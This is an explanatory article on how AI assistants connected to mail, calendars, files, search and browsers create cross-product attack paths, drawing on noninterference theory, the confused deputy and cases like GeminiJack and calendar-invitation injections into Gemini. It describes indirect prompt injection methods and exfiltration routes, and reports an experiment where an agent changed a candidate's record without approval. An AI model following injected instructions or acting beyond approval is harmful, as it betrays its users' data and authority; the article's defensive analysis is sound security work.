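# Security risk when one AI model is built into many connected products

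## How one assistant comes to connect email, search, cloud and browser

An AI assistant is a language model and the software around it, which together read a person's data and may act for that person in other products. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI now connect their assistants to email, calendars, file stores, web search, business software and browsers. Many of these products belong to one product family, the set of a company's products that share a model, an account system or data. The connections create a security problem that reviewing each product separately can miss. Text a stranger sends to one product can change what the assistant does with data from a second product, and the result can leave through a third product.

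### What the model has in front of it

A language model on its own has no access to anyone's inbox. It takes in text, called the context, and produces a continuation. The software around the model has to put everything the model needs for the task into the context. Standing instructions from the company that runs the assistant usually come first. The user's request follows, with the earlier turns of the conversation and perhaps notes saved from older conversations. The rest comes from retrieval, which finds emails, files or web pages and copies all or part of them into the context.

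Some retrieval is plain keyword search, but much of it uses embeddings. A second model turns each passage into a long list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. The software then picks the passages whose lists are closest to the list for the request. This calculation measures relevance but not who wrote the passage, so a stranger's passage is as likely to be picked as an equally relevant one from the user's manager, unless a developer adds a filter.

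Tool use lets the assistant take actions as well as answer questions. The software gives the model a list of functions, such as searching the mailbox or creating a calendar event. When the model's output contains a call to one of them, the software runs the function and adds the result to the context, and the model continues. This loop can repeat many times for a single request. Systems that work this way are called agents.

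An assistant needs permission to open a file. In the simplest design it uses the user's permissions, so it can open whatever the user can open and nothing else. On its July earnings call, Microsoft (2026) described such an arrangement for Dynamics 365, its business software, where agents work under the same permissions, rules and audit trails as any other user. Other designs give the assistant its own identity and rights. Using the user's permissions is a good defence against users who try to open files they aren't allowed to see, but it does little against a stranger whose text steers the assistant, because the stranger can then use the assistant to reach whatever the user can.

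A stranger's text can steer the assistant because a model receives instructions and all other text through the same input. Telephone networks once had a similar problem. Control signals travelled on the same line as the caller's voice, so a caller who whistled the right tones could operate the switch. *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) recounts that this was fixed when AT&T redesigned the switch and a new standard moved the control signals to a separate channel. In an SQL injection attack, somebody types a database command into a form that expects a name or an address, and the database runs it. Programmers prevent this in a similar way, by sending the command and the typed input separately so that the database can never treat the input as a command.

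David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025) that no such cure exists for language models. A model only predicts the next token, which is a word or piece of a word, and has no built-in distinction between data and instructions. Developers can mark a passage as data, train the model to rank some instructions above others, or scan for suspicious content. These measures make attacks less likely to work, but David C thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever solve the problem completely. Some vendors advertise filters that catch 95% of attacks. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), the software developer Simon Willison writes that in web security this is "very much a failing grade", and that an attacker can rephrase an instruction in endless ways.

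The weakness is hard to remove partly because it closely resembles what people want from an assistant. Someone who asks an assistant to deal with a letter wants it to act on the requests in the letter.

This allows indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in content that the model reads while doing something else for the user. David C gives the example of a recruiter whose software asks a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in their CV telling the model to approve it, and so influences a system they have never used. Willison distinguishes this from jailbreaking, in which the user tries to persuade a model to break its rules. He thinks developers who confuse the two tend to dismiss prompt injection as an embarrassment for someone else.

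Google describes the same route to users of Workspace, its suite of office products. An attacker shares malicious content with someone, who then unknowingly refers to it in a request to Gemini. If Google's systems detect this, Gemini may warn the user, leave out the malicious item, or use none of the user's content.

### One request and the boundaries it crosses

A trust boundary is a point in a system where data or requests pass between parts that should be trusted to different degrees. An assistant that handles a harmless request such as "prepare me for tomorrow's meeting" in the obvious way crosses a trust boundary at every step.

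1. The assistant looks up the event in the calendar. The title, the guest list and the description come from whoever organised the meeting, and that person may work for another company. Outside text has now entered the context, by way of the user's own calendar.
2. It searches the mailbox for messages about the meeting. Anyone who knows the address can put a message there. The same search turns up confidential mail, so the results mix what strangers wrote with what the user would never show a stranger.
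3. It opens a proposal, a budget and the notes from last time. Here the assistant crosses into the employer's private files, and it does so with the user's right of access.
4. It looks up the guest's company on the web. This boundary has traffic in both directions: pages come in from authors whom nobody has vetted, and the search query goes out, possibly with words in it that came from the mail or the files.
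5. It delivers the briefing. If the display loads images from the web or offers links, there is another way out. If the assistant saves the briefing in a shared folder, new readers get it, and perhaps their assistants do too.

The connections between services are even closer in a browser, because the assistant may be working on an open page while the user is logged in to other sites in the same window.

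A human secretary would cross most of the same boundaries, but would remember that the odd remark in the invitation came from outside. After step four, the assistant's context holds the invitation, the mail, the budget and the web pages in one sequence. The software can label each piece, but the labels are just more text, and nothing forces the model to follow them.

### The four parts of a cross-product path

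A hostile organiser could put instructions in the meeting invitation, but the invitation alone would do no damage. Several conditions must be met to create a cross-product path, in which content that enters one product causes harm through another.

An attack needs an entry point, the product through which an outsider's content reaches the model. Here it is the calendar, but it could as easily be mail, a shared file or a web page. That content must then share a context with something worth stealing or changing, which routinely happens through retrieval. The assistant must also have authority that the outsider lacks. Here it can open a budget that the organiser cannot, so the organiser can use that access if the model follows their instruction. Finally, data needs an exit channel, a product or feature through which it leaves the control of the user or the company. Willison considers the possibilities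 almost limitless, because any tool that can make a web request, load an image or offer a link to click can be an exit channel.

Willison's "lethal trifecta" is the best-known description of this danger. He published it in June 2025, days after researchers disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw of this type in Microsoft 365 Copilot. It combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. Untrusted content arrives at the entry point, borrowed authority gives the assistant access to private data, and external communication is the exit channel. All three meet in the shared context, which Willison assumes when he describes one agent that combines them.

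The trifecta describes data theft, but an assistant with borrowed authority can do more than read private data. If it deletes files or changes a setting on a stranger's instructions, it does harm without sending any data out, so this kind of attack path doesn't need an exit channel.

Willison names 17 products in which he had seen this sort of data theft between April 2023 and June 2025, including products from OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Slack and Anthropic. The vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by closing the exit through which the data left. That fix left the model as easy to mislead as before, which is why David C calls language models "inherently confusable". The phrase refers to the confused deputy, a program that somebody tricks into using its own authority for a person who lacks it.

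Cutting the assistant's borrowed authority would be a more fundamental fix. David C repeats a rule that came out of an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista, that when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's level. The rule is appealingly simple, but in the meeting request example, an assistant that had read an outsider's invitation could no longer open the budget, and the user would get a less detailed briefing.

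Email accepts messages from strangers, the file store shows documents to people entitled to see them, and web search sends out queries and brings back pages. A tester who examined any one of these products alone could find nothing wrong with it. An attack path forms when one context joins them, and removing any necessary part closes it. People often call this risk emergent, which can make it sound mysterious, but anyone can find the path by mapping how the products connect.

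The fault lies partly in the model, which can follow injected instructions, but the harm depends on what else the model can reach. If the same model could read only public web pages and had no tools, a successful injection would produce a bad summary.

A single product can have everything an attack needs. A mailbox, for example, takes in strangers' text, holds private data and can send messages. Willison cites a connector for GitHub, the code-hosting service, that could read public reports from anyone, open private code and publish changes. Connecting several products multiplies the possible combinations. If each of five products could serve as the entry point, the source of private data and the exit, there would be 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 combinations, only five of them within a single product. Many of the other 120 would fail in practice, but a product-by-product review would not examine any of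 them.

In *Shifting from Injection to Interaction*, Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026) argue that most research treats the model as the final target of an attack, when it often carries older web weaknesses from one part of a system to another. In one of their examples, an eavesdropper intercepts the embeddings behind a search feature and reconstructs personal data from them. The user sees a single web application, but the failure comes from how its interface, embedding model, database and retrieval step interact. This example concerns layers within one application, so it supports the argument about product families only by analogy.

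### How far the integration has gone

Google has built its assistant, Gemini, into the widest range of products. Its chief executive told investors in July that Gemini was "deeply integrated across all of our Cloud products", which he said included Workspace, data analytics and cybersecurity (Pichai, 2026, *Q2 2026 earnings call*). AI Mode, the conversational form of Google Search, had passed 1 billion monthly users, and Google was adding agents and "personal intelligence" to Search. The Gemini app, which now offers a personalised agent called Gemini Spark, had 950 million monthly users in July. It had passed 1 billion by the end of October (Rijo, 2026, *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*).

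Microsoft's numbers are smaller but more relevant to the problem, because Microsoft 365 Copilot is designed to work on an employer's mail and documents. In July Microsoft reported more than 30 million paid seats, up from 20 million a quarter earlier and equal to roughly 7% of Microsoft 365's more than 450 million commercial customers (Directions on Microsoft, 2026). In October the company gave no new total, but *Microsoft Q1 Earnings* (Millward, 2026) reported that daily use had grown by nearly 50% in three months. Microsoft had also announced a single "super app" combining chat, multi-step tasks, long-running agents and coding for consumers and businesses.

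OpenAI began with a popular chatbot and few products around it. ChatGPT has since gained web search, tools for creating and editing files, and connections to other companies' services, including Canva for design and Instacart for groceries, according to the investor research site Sacra. OpenAI released a browser, ChatGPT Atlas, in October 2025, and its chief information security officer wrote publicly about prompt injection in it that same week. In July 2026 the company released ChatGPT Work, which Willison, in *30 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"*, finds "extraordinarily confusing" and very powerful. At its developer day in September, OpenAI reported over 1.2 billion weekly users for ChatGPT and over 35 million for ChatGPT Work and its coding agent Codex, according to IT之家's *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026). The ChatGPT figure is probably too high, because people with several accounts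 or devices can be counted more than once, as OpenAI acknowledges in a study cited by Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* (2026).

These figures measure reach and are a poor guide to exposure. A person who asks AI Mode about the weather puts no private data at risk. The most relevant number here would be how many people have connected mail, files and the web in one assistant, but none of the figures measures that. The 30 million Copilot seats are probably the closest available figure.

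The phrase "one model behind many products" can also mislead, because the products share context and permissions more than they share a model. Microsoft is separating the context, the memory and the available actions from any particular model, so that every model is replaceable. Millward reports that 90% of Copilot queries now go through a mode that routes tasks across several models. Changing the model would leave the path from the invitation to the budget in place.

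Products from different companies can also share a service. Microsoft told investors on its July call that it had recently introduced Web IQ, which supplies agents with information from across the web, and that ChatGPT was already using it.

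## Why secure parts can form an insecure whole

Reviewing each product more thoroughly can't fully make up for leaving out the paths between products. In the late 1980s, the computer scientist Daryl McCullough described two systems that each met a mathematical definition of security, and showed that they leaked information when connected.

### Noninterference

Military computers of that period held information at several levels of secrecy and served users with different clearances. The theory needs only two levels, high for secret and low for public. Stopping low users from opening high files isn't enough, because a malicious program that a cleared user runs can read a secret and pass it on in some less obvious way.

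Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, proposed a test that works however the secret travels. Run the system on a sequence of inputs and note what the low user sees. Then delete every high input from the sequence and run it again. If the low user sees exactly the same thing both times, for every possible sequence, the system satisfies noninterference. As a formula:

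low(w) = low(purge(w)) for every input sequence w

Here low(w) is the outputs that the low user sees when the system processes w, and purge(w) is w without its high inputs. The research institute SRI, whose scientists developed the theory, credits it with giving military secrecy policies a formal basis.

UC Davis' *Lecture 13, April 27* (2026) describes a machine that stores one high bit and one low bit. Heidi, who has clearance, can change the high bit, and Lara, who has none, can change the low bit. After every command from either of them, the machine shows Lara the low bit. In the lecture's example, Heidi gives two commands and Lara gives four, so Lara sees 0001111, including the starting value. Without Heidi's commands, she would see 00111. The machine fails the test because Lara can tell from the two extra digits that someone else is using it, even though Heidi never changed the low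 bit. It would pass if it showed Lara the low bit only after her own commands.

In an office assistant, the confidential budget has a high security level and a hostile meeting organiser has a low one. Noninterference would require that everything the organiser can observe, including replies and web requests, stay the same whether or not anyone wrote the budget.

### Two secure systems that leak when connected

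Goguen and Meseguer's formula suits deterministic systems, whose outputs follow entirely from their inputs. In a network, messages arrive at unpredictable moments, so researchers needed a version that allows for chance. One such version, deducibility security, requires that nothing a low user sees ever lets them rule out any sequence of high inputs.

*Noninterference and the composability of security properties* (McCullough, 1988) examines what happens to properties like this when systems are joined. *Romulus, a Computer Security Properties Modeling Environment* (Brackin, Foley and colleagues, 1996), a report for the US Air Force that McCullough co-wrote, gives an example with two systems, A and B.

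System A receives and sends secret messages at unpredictable times. At some point it sends a public "stop" signal. It then publicly reports whether the total number of secret messages received and sent so far was odd or even.

The announcement doesn't tell Lara how many secret messages came in, because A can always send one more secret message, making either announcement compatible with any number of incoming ones. If she sees "even", for example, two secret messages may have come in and none gone out, or one may have come in and one gone out. System B is secure for the same reason, since it works the same way except that it receives the stop signal instead of sending it.

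Now connect them, so that A's secret outputs go to B, B's go to A, and A's stop signal goes to B. Let s be the number of secret messages that pass between the two. Let x be the number that reach A from outside, and y the number that reach B from outside. Then:

- A counts s + x.
- B counts s + y.
- The announcements differ exactly when x + y is odd.

If three messages pass between A and B and none come from outside, both systems announce "odd". One secret message to A from outside raises its count to four, and the announcements disagree. Lara, who sees both, then knows that at least one secret message came in. She couldn't have learned this from either system alone. (The argument assumes that messages arrive instantly, so that none is on its way when the signal comes.)

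The leak appears because each system relied on an extra secret output to hide an extra secret input. Once the systems are connected, A's extra output is also an extra input for B, so it changes both counts and no longer hides anything. No test of A alone could have found the leak, because A behaves as it did before.

Lara learns very little here, but two systems can leak when connected even if neither leaks at all on its own. McLean (1994), in *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets*, shows this with a similar example that adds probabilities. Each of his two components shows a public notice half the time when it has no secret work pending. If the components are fast enough, they never have work pending when it matters, and a malicious program can't affect how often either notice appears, so each component alone leaks nothing. Once they are connected, the program can choose whether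 both notices appear together a quarter of the time or never. McLean puts the resulting leak at about 0.17 bits per symbol, or roughly one bit of secret information for every six signals. Brackin and colleagues add that it isn't difficult to combine several slightly leaky systems into a very leaky one.

### Properties that survive connection

McCullough traced the failure to how B handles the stop signal. If the signal is the first event in B's history, B can only announce "even". If a secret message arrives just before the signal, B can announce "odd" instead. A secret input therefore affects what Lara sees only when a public input follows it.

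His stronger property, restrictiveness, closes this gap. A restrictive system responds to a public input in the same way whether or not a secret input came immediately before. More exactly, if two states of the system differ only in secret information, inputs with the same public part must lead to states that also differ only in secret information. Any public output possible from one state must also be possible from the other, and the resulting states must again differ only in secret information. The system must also accept every input at any time, because a sender could learn something about its state from a refusal.

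Connecting two restrictive components produces a restrictive system, a result from McCullough's *A hookup theorem for multilevel security* (1990). This can be proved by treating the joined system's state as a pair of states, one from each component, and calling two pairs equivalent if they match in everything public. Every event either happens inside one component or is a message between the two. Each component, being restrictive, keeps its own half equivalent, so the pairs stay equivalent and the joined system is restrictive.

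Such properties can be stricter than security requires. The UC Davis lecture discusses another, strong noninterference, which forbids secret output unless a secret input caused it. This rules out a system that only copies public data into a secret file, even though Lara sees none of its output.

McLean looked for a general account of which security properties survive when systems are joined. He observed that nobody can check this kind of security one run at a time. A run in which Lara sees "even" is neither secure nor insecure on its own, because what she can infer depends on which other runs were possible. Each property in his framework therefore requires that if certain runs are possible, certain others are too. He examined three ways of joining systems: side by side without contact, in a one-way chain, and with feedback, where the second system also sends messages to the first.

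| Property | Further run that must be possible | Side by side | One-way chain | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separability | Secret events of one run with public events of another | Survives | Survives | Survives |
| Noninference | The same run without any secret events | Survives | Survives | Survives |
| Generalized noninterference | Secret inputs of one run with public events of another; secret outputs may change | Survives | Survives | Not in general |
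| Generalized noninference | The same run without secret inputs; secret outputs may change | Survives | Survives | Not in general |

McLean concludes that feedback causes the insecurity in McCullough's example. With feedback, A's outputs must be compatible with B, and B's replies with A. This rules out many runs that were possible before, including some that had helped hide the secret. Zakinthinos and Lee (1995) proved McCullough's conjecture that connecting systems without feedback preserves noninterference, and gave a method of connecting them that preserves it even with feedback. In the UC Davis version of this method, a secret message reaches the next component only after the next public input or output.

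Security properties that still hold however components are combined also have drawbacks. Separability, for example, doesn't let public events influence secret ones, so a system that satisfies it couldn't record public activity in a log sent over a secret channel.

Cryptographers have an even stronger positive result. In 2001 Ran Canetti published a framework called universal composability, which compares a protocol with an imaginary trusted party that does the same job perfectly. The comparison includes an environment, which stands for everything else on the network. It chooses the inputs, receives the outputs and may cooperate with the attacker. A protocol π achieves the ideal task F if for every attacker A there is a simulated attacker S such that, for every environment Z:

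EXEC(π, A, Z) ≈ EXEC(F, S, Z)

EXEC is the environment's final guess about which of the two it interacted with, and ≈ means that the guesses are practically indistinguishable. Canetti's theorem then lets a designer prove a larger system secure with the trusted party in it, and afterwards replace the trusted party with the real protocol. The proof still holds when any number of other protocols run at the same time.

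The composition theorem gives a very strong guarantee, but its assumptions are strict. Someone has to specify the ideal task completely. Copies of the protocol may interact with the outside only through the inputs and outputs in that specification, and in the basic theorem they may not share secret state. Canetti and Tal Rabin needed a separate theorem, in 2003, for sessions that share something such as a signing key. Canetti and Marc Fischlin also showed in 2001 that some simple tasks, including commitment (the digital equivalent of handing over a sealed envelope), can't meet the definition without trusted setup.

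### A component that nobody can specify

All these positive theorems start with parts already proved secure. No such proof exists for a large language model, and nobody has described a model's behaviour precisely enough to start one. An engineer can list the states of McCullough's system B on a sheet of paper, but a language model accepts any text, and its developers find out what it does with a given text mostly by trying it. McLean's theorems don't help much either, because the most general ones require knowledge of what the system does, and the simpler ones still require each part to have a known property.

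Agents make this problem worse because they call tools in a loop. That loop is feedback in McLean's sense, the arrangement of components that preserves the fewest security properties.

McLean shows that an update can also make a secure system insecure, even if the new version does only things that the old version could have done. Suppose a system can produce any output regardless of its inputs, so its outputs reveal nothing about its secret inputs. If an update restricts it to runs in which each secret input reappears as the next public output, it reveals every secret, although each of those runs was possible before. By the same reasoning, a model update that only makes answers more predictable could create a leak, and tests of the older model wouldn't rule that out.

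Noninterference is also the wrong goal for much of what an assistant does. The version that protects against tampering would require that a stranger's text never affect what the user gets, so an assistant that met it couldn't summarise the user's mail.

McCullough's negative result, that secure parts don't guarantee a secure whole, still applies when a part is unspecified. But it doesn't show that any particular assistant leaks, or how often assistants do. Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, still list compositional security as an open problem, and argue that defences aimed at single points rarely combine to protect the whole system. For example, training a model not to memorise private data doesn't stop a retrieval step from fetching too much.

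The old theory does offer one way to deal with a component that nobody understands, which is to confine it. Under the Bell–LaPadula rules, an older military scheme, an untrusted program may read only information at or below its own level and write only to places at or above it. Brackin and colleagues show that if every component is either provably restrictive or confined in this way, the whole system is restrictive, and a malicious program inside it can't leak anything to a lower level, even if nobody knows how that program works.

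This would also work for a language model if the software around it enforced the rules, but it would make the model much less useful. An assistant that had read the confidential budget could no longer send anything to an outsider, not even a harmless reply about the time of a meeting. Bell–LaPadula exempts "trusted processes", which are programs that must work at several levels, such as file servers. Today's office assistants do the same kind of work, but without the proof that would justify exempting them. Less drastic confinement would need provenance tracking, so that the software could treat the reply differently from the budget.

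### The confused deputy

Secrecy theorems deal with leaked information, whereas the confused deputy is a problem of misused authority. The standard account is Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988). It tells a story that Hardy describes as nearly true, with inessential details changed. The events took place about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare's customers could use a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the computer can run. If they wanted debugging information, they gave the compiler the name of a file to put it in. The compiler also collected statistics on how people used the programming language and saved them to a file in its own directory. To allow this, Tymshare's engineers gave it permission to write anywhere in that directory, which also held the billing records. One day a customer entered the billing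 file's name as the place to put the debugging information. The customer didn't have permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, and it overwrote the billing records.

Hardy had trouble finding anything to blame. The code that wrote the debugging file was correct when written, but became wrong when somebody later gave the compiler an extra permission. The obvious repairs also had problems. Making the compiler reject all files in that directory would have blocked people who had a legitimate reason to write there. Making it reject the billing file by name would have left other sensitive files in the directory unprotected, and engineers would have had to change the compiler whenever they added another. The rule for deciding whether a program could open a file eventually contained fourteen "ands" and "ors".

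The compiler had authority from two sources, the customer and its own permission, and no way to indicate which one it was using. Tymshare added a way to switch between the two, but soon had programs that needed more than two. Hardy's preferred solution is the capability, a token that identifies a file and carries the right to use it. A customer who wants debugging information gives the compiler a capability for the output file, but can't give it one for the billing records because the customer doesn't have one.

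An AI assistant is in much the same position as Hardy's compiler, and Natanzi and Tang list the "cross-tool confused deputy" among the weaknesses of agents. But Hardy's solution, capabilities, only partly works for assistants. His compiler had separate code for statistics and for debugging information, so an engineer could attach the right authority to each piece of code. When a model tries to open a file, the software can't reliably determine whether the user's request or a stranger's email led to it. Capabilities can still limit what the assistant can reach during a task, which reduces the damage from a stranger's instructions but doesn't stop the assistant from following them.

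### Three bugs in Facebook's "View As"

Facebook disclosed a breach on September 28, 2018 that involved no AI. View As was a privacy feature that let people look at their own profile as somebody else would see it. According to the company's account, by its vice president Guy Rosen, the attackers depended on three separate bugs:

1. View As should have been for viewing only, but one box, meant for birthday greetings, also offered the option to post a video.
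2. A new version of the video uploader, which Facebook had introduced in July 2017, wrongly created an access token with the permissions of the mobile app. An access token is a digital key that keeps a person logged in.
3. When the uploader appeared inside View As, it created the token for the person whose view the user had chosen, instead of for the user.

Together the bugs gave attackers access tokens that let them into other people's accounts. Facebook fixed the flaw, switched off View As, and reset the tokens of almost 50 million accounts it believed the attack had affected, and of another 40 million as a precaution. Two weeks later it lowered its estimate of stolen tokens to about 30 million. The attackers had taken names and contact details from 15 million people, those and other personal details from 14 million, and no information from the remaining million.

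This is a less pure case than McCullough's because the first two bugs were faults on their own. A careful review of View As might have found the video option, and one of the uploader might have found the overly powerful token. The third bug existed only in the combination. The uploader's design relied on the person using the page being the person whose identity the page carried, which was a reasonable assumption anywhere except inside View As. The new uploader had been in use for fourteen months when Facebook disclosed the breach. Microsoft's signing-key breach of 2023 also involved several separate failures.

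### An experiment with agent skills

To measure how much of the trouble comes from the combination itself, researchers have to run the same tasks with and without it, because a list of breaches can't show this. Zheng, Li and colleagues did so in *CoSA* in October 2026. They studied agent skills, which are packages of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent loads for a particular kind of work. The skills came from a public collection, and each had passed an automated security scan.

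The researchers tested an agent on 60 tasks, giving it either several skills that together suited the task or only one of those skills. They kept the request, starting data, rules, model, other tools and permissions the same. They counted a violation only if something forbidden actually happened, such as protected information reaching an unauthorised recipient, a lasting change without approval, or an unauthorised program starting to run.

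| | Several skills | One skill |
|---|---|---|
| Requests that led to a violation | 41 of 60 (68%) | 5 of 60 (8%) |
| Tasks completed | 55 of 60 (92%) | 55 of 60 (92%) |

A company that checked only whether the work got done would have seen no difference between the two conditions.

In one recruiting case, an agent used three skills. The first assessed how well a candidate fitted a job, the second recommended a next step, and the third could update the candidate's record. The agent treated the recommendation as permission and moved the candidate to the next stage, though nobody had approved the change. Each skill worked as described, but the third could take the recommendation as input, and nothing checked whether anyone had approved it.

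Zheng and colleagues chose combinations of skills that seemed likely to conflict, and their requests could name the skills or steps to use. They wanted to find out how conflicts arise, and they don't offer the 68% as an estimate of how often agents run into them unprompted. The rate could be far lower among combinations that people happen to install. This selection affects the comparison between the two conditions less, since both used the same 60 requests.

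One weakness of the comparison is that taking skills away from an agent also takes away some of its means of doing harm. An agent without the record-updating skill, for example, has fewer ways to make an unauthorised update. The agents completed 55 tasks in both conditions, so the single-skill agents probably didn't avoid causing harm simply by doing less work, but the 55 tasks may not have been the same ones in each condition.

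## Content from one product steering actions in another

Products that never exchange data directly can still affect one another through an assistant. A calendar has no connection to a window motor, and calendar developers have no reason to consider one. But if an assistant reads the calendar and can also open the window, an event title written by a stranger is part of the context when the model decides whether to open the window. Neither product's access rules apply within that context.

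Researchers have shown several times that content from one product can steer what Google's Gemini does in another. Google fixed each of the flaws described here. Only one fix separated two products, while the others left the products connected but made the connection harder to abuse.

### A calendar invitation that could open a window

*Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025) describes Gemini as a coordinating model that plans each task and passes the steps to specialised agents. One agent reads Gmail, another reads the calendar, and another operates Google Home, which controls household devices. On Android phones, a utilities agent can also open web pages and other apps. The agents' results go into the conversation, where they can influence the next step.

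The researchers put instructions into the titles of calendar invitations, the subject lines of emails and the names of shared documents, and sent them to their own accounts. They then asked Gemini an everyday question, such as what meetings they had coming up. An attacker would need only the victim's email address. The paper describes 14 scenarios in five classes. The table gives the researchers' risk rating for each, followed by their estimate of the risk with better defences.

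| Class | What the outside text affected | Scenarios and ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Short-term context poisoning | Gemini's answers in the current conversation | Phishing: very high → medium. Abusive messages: high → low. Spam: medium → very low |
| Long-term memory poisoning | Information saved for later conversations | Disinformation: low → very low |
| Tool misuse | The product that the text came through | Deleting calendar events: medium → very low |
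| Automatic agent invocation | A different Google product | Opening windows: critical → medium. Switching on the boiler, controlling lights: high → low |
| Automatic app invocation | Another app on the phone | Video streaming, email theft, a worm: critical → medium. Theft of meeting details: very high → medium. Locating the user: high → low. Downloading a file: medium → very low |

The last two classes are the clearest cross-product paths, because text that enters through one product triggers an action in another. They contain nine of the 14 scenarios, including all four that the researchers rated critical. The evidence is weakest for the worm, a message that would spread from each victim to their contacts. The paper presents it as something an attacker could build from the email theft, but doesn't describe running one.

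The design relied on two false assumptions. The first was that an event title describes an event, but a stranger can type anything there. The second was that whatever Gemini did after the user spoke was what the user wanted. *Gemini's Secret Affair* (2026), a later study by Yair of the security company SafeBreach, reports that Google already stopped outside text from immediately setting off an unrelated agent. But the action could wait until the user next replied.

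Nassi and colleagues rated risk with a method they adapted from a security standard for cars. They scored the impact of each scenario by its worst effect on the victim's money, daily life, safety or privacy. For likelihood, they averaged six scores from 0 to 3. An attack scored higher if it needed less equipment, expertise, inside knowledge, preparation or cooperation from the victim, and if it could happen at any time. They then used a grid to combine impact and likelihood into one rating. Ten of the 14 scenarios (71%) were rated high or worse. The paper reports 73%, perhaps because it counts the video scenario twice, once for each of two entry points.

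The lower ratings are also the researchers' own estimates. They chose five defences, assumed these were in place, and judged how much harder an attack would become. They didn't test Google's repairs. One defence keeps each agent's context separate, and another stops agents from launching one another. A third runs a request with and without the outside data and asks the user for confirmation if the outcomes differ. This resembles Goguen and Meseguer's test of deleting inputs to see whether anything changes.

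The researchers assumed that, with all five defences in place, an attacker would need expert knowledge of AI, a cluster of graphics processors, detailed knowledge of the defences and several months. That gives scores of 1, 1, 3, 0, 0 and 2, and their average of 1.17 falls within the "unlikely" range of 0.6 to 1.2. One more point would have made the attacks "moderately likely" and returned the six most serious scenarios to a high rating. The lower ratings therefore depend heavily on a guess about how difficult the attacks would be for a determined attacker.

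Google's fixes overlapped only partly with that list. In its reply, which Nassi and colleagues print in full, Google says that Gemini now asks for confirmation before risky operations involving Workspace data, other applications or devices. Google also improved its detection of unsafe links and deployed a classifier that looks for malicious instructions in content. It reran the researchers' prompts with many variations and reports that the defences held, but gives no success rates. Google also calls the scenarios "theoretical", although the researchers had filmed demonstrations on the live service.

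Even with these changes, calendar text and Google Home's functions can still share a context. A post about the research, Schneier on Security's *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks Against LLM Assistants* (2025), argues, as David C does, that today's defences can't rule out such attacks, and adds that solving the problem would need new science.

### Cloud logs and search histories

Outside text can also reach a model by routes other than messages. In *The Trifecta*, the security company Tenable describes three flaws it found in separate parts of Gemini. (The name is unrelated to Willison's lethal trifecta.) Two let outside text in, and the third let data out.

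| Part of Gemini | How outside text came in | What it reached | Assumption that failed | What Google changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud Assist, which explains activity logs to Google Cloud customers | Anyone could send a request to a customer's public service, which recorded it in a log | The summary that the customer's staff read, in which a phishing link appeared | A log is a passive record | Log summaries no longer contain clickable links |
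| Search personalisation, which adapts answers to a person's search history | A web page could add searches to a visitor's history | The user's saved information and location | The user made every search in the history | Google withdrew the affected model and continued to strengthen the feature |
| Browsing tool, which fetches web pages | Through some other entry point | The user's saved information and location | Filtering the displayed answer is enough to keep data in | Google now blocks this exit during indirect prompt injection |

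The log flaw was open to the most attackers of the three, because a sender needed no account with the customer and didn't need to know who worked there. The sender's text would reach staff when they had asked Gemini to explain what was happening in their systems and were probably inclined to believe the answer.

The harm Tenable demonstrated was more limited, since someone still had to follow the link and give away a password. Tenable says only that it should also have been possible for injected text to make Cloud Assist look up a company's cloud resources and mistakes in its access settings, because the assistant has permission to query the resources.

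Google's fix for Cloud Assist restricts what the assistant displays. A stranger can still get text into the log, and the model can still read it when someone asks for an explanation. Removing the clickable link makes phishing much less convenient, but the text of a summary could still mislead its reader. Google went further with search personalisation, where it withdrew a model instead of only restricting its output.

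The search flaw also shows how a record can become a security risk when it is put to a new use. People used to look through their search history to find old pages, and an unwanted entry was a nuisance at most. Once Gemini began using the history to decide how to answer, it mattered for security who could add entries, even though the list itself hadn't changed.

### GeminiJack

Gemini Enterprise is a version of the assistant that companies connect to their own mail, calendars and documents. The company chooses these sources in advance, and the assistant can draw on them for every query. Researchers at Noma Security, an AI security firm, found that an outsider could plant instructions in those sources, and named the flaw GeminiJack.

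The stranger could plant instructions in an email, an invitation or a shared document. They had no effect until an employee searched for a related subject, such as the company's budgets. Gemini then retrieved the planted text along with the genuine material and followed its instructions to collect other emails, calendar entries or documents. An image address in the answer carried the results out. Noma calls the attack zero-click because the victim only had to use the assistant normally. The employee also got the information they had asked for, so nothing seemed wrong.

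Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Fixes Zero Click Gemini Enterprise Flaw That Exposed Corporate Data* quotes Noma, which locates the failure at the trust boundary between user-controlled content and the model's processing of instructions. The design treated content as safe because it came from a source the company had approved. But approving a mail system as a source doesn't mean approving every message in it, and much of the mail comes from outside the company.

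Google changed how Gemini Enterprise and Vertex AI Search, its product for building search features, work with their retrieval and indexing systems. It also completely separated the two products, so Vertex AI Search no longer shares Gemini Enterprise's model-based workflows or retrieval. A flaw in one product's workflow should no longer automatically affect the other. This is the only Gemini repair described here that separated products.

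The separation doesn't protect an employee's mail from a stranger's document inside Gemini Enterprise, which is designed to answer questions using both. That protection depends on the rest of the repair, which Google hasn't explained. Sasi Levi, who leads security research at Noma, says in SC Media's *Google addresses ‘GeminiJack’ exploit affecting Gemini Enterprise* that Noma doesn't know which changes Google made. But Noma's own post states that the repair deals with the core confusion between instructions and content. Noma may have confirmed that its attack no longer works, but without the details it can't know whether a different attack would work.

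There is better evidence for the flaw than for the fix. Google told reporters that Noma's description was accurate and that it had mitigated the problem, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Patches Gemini Enterprise Vulnerability Exposing Corporate Data*.

### Phone notifications

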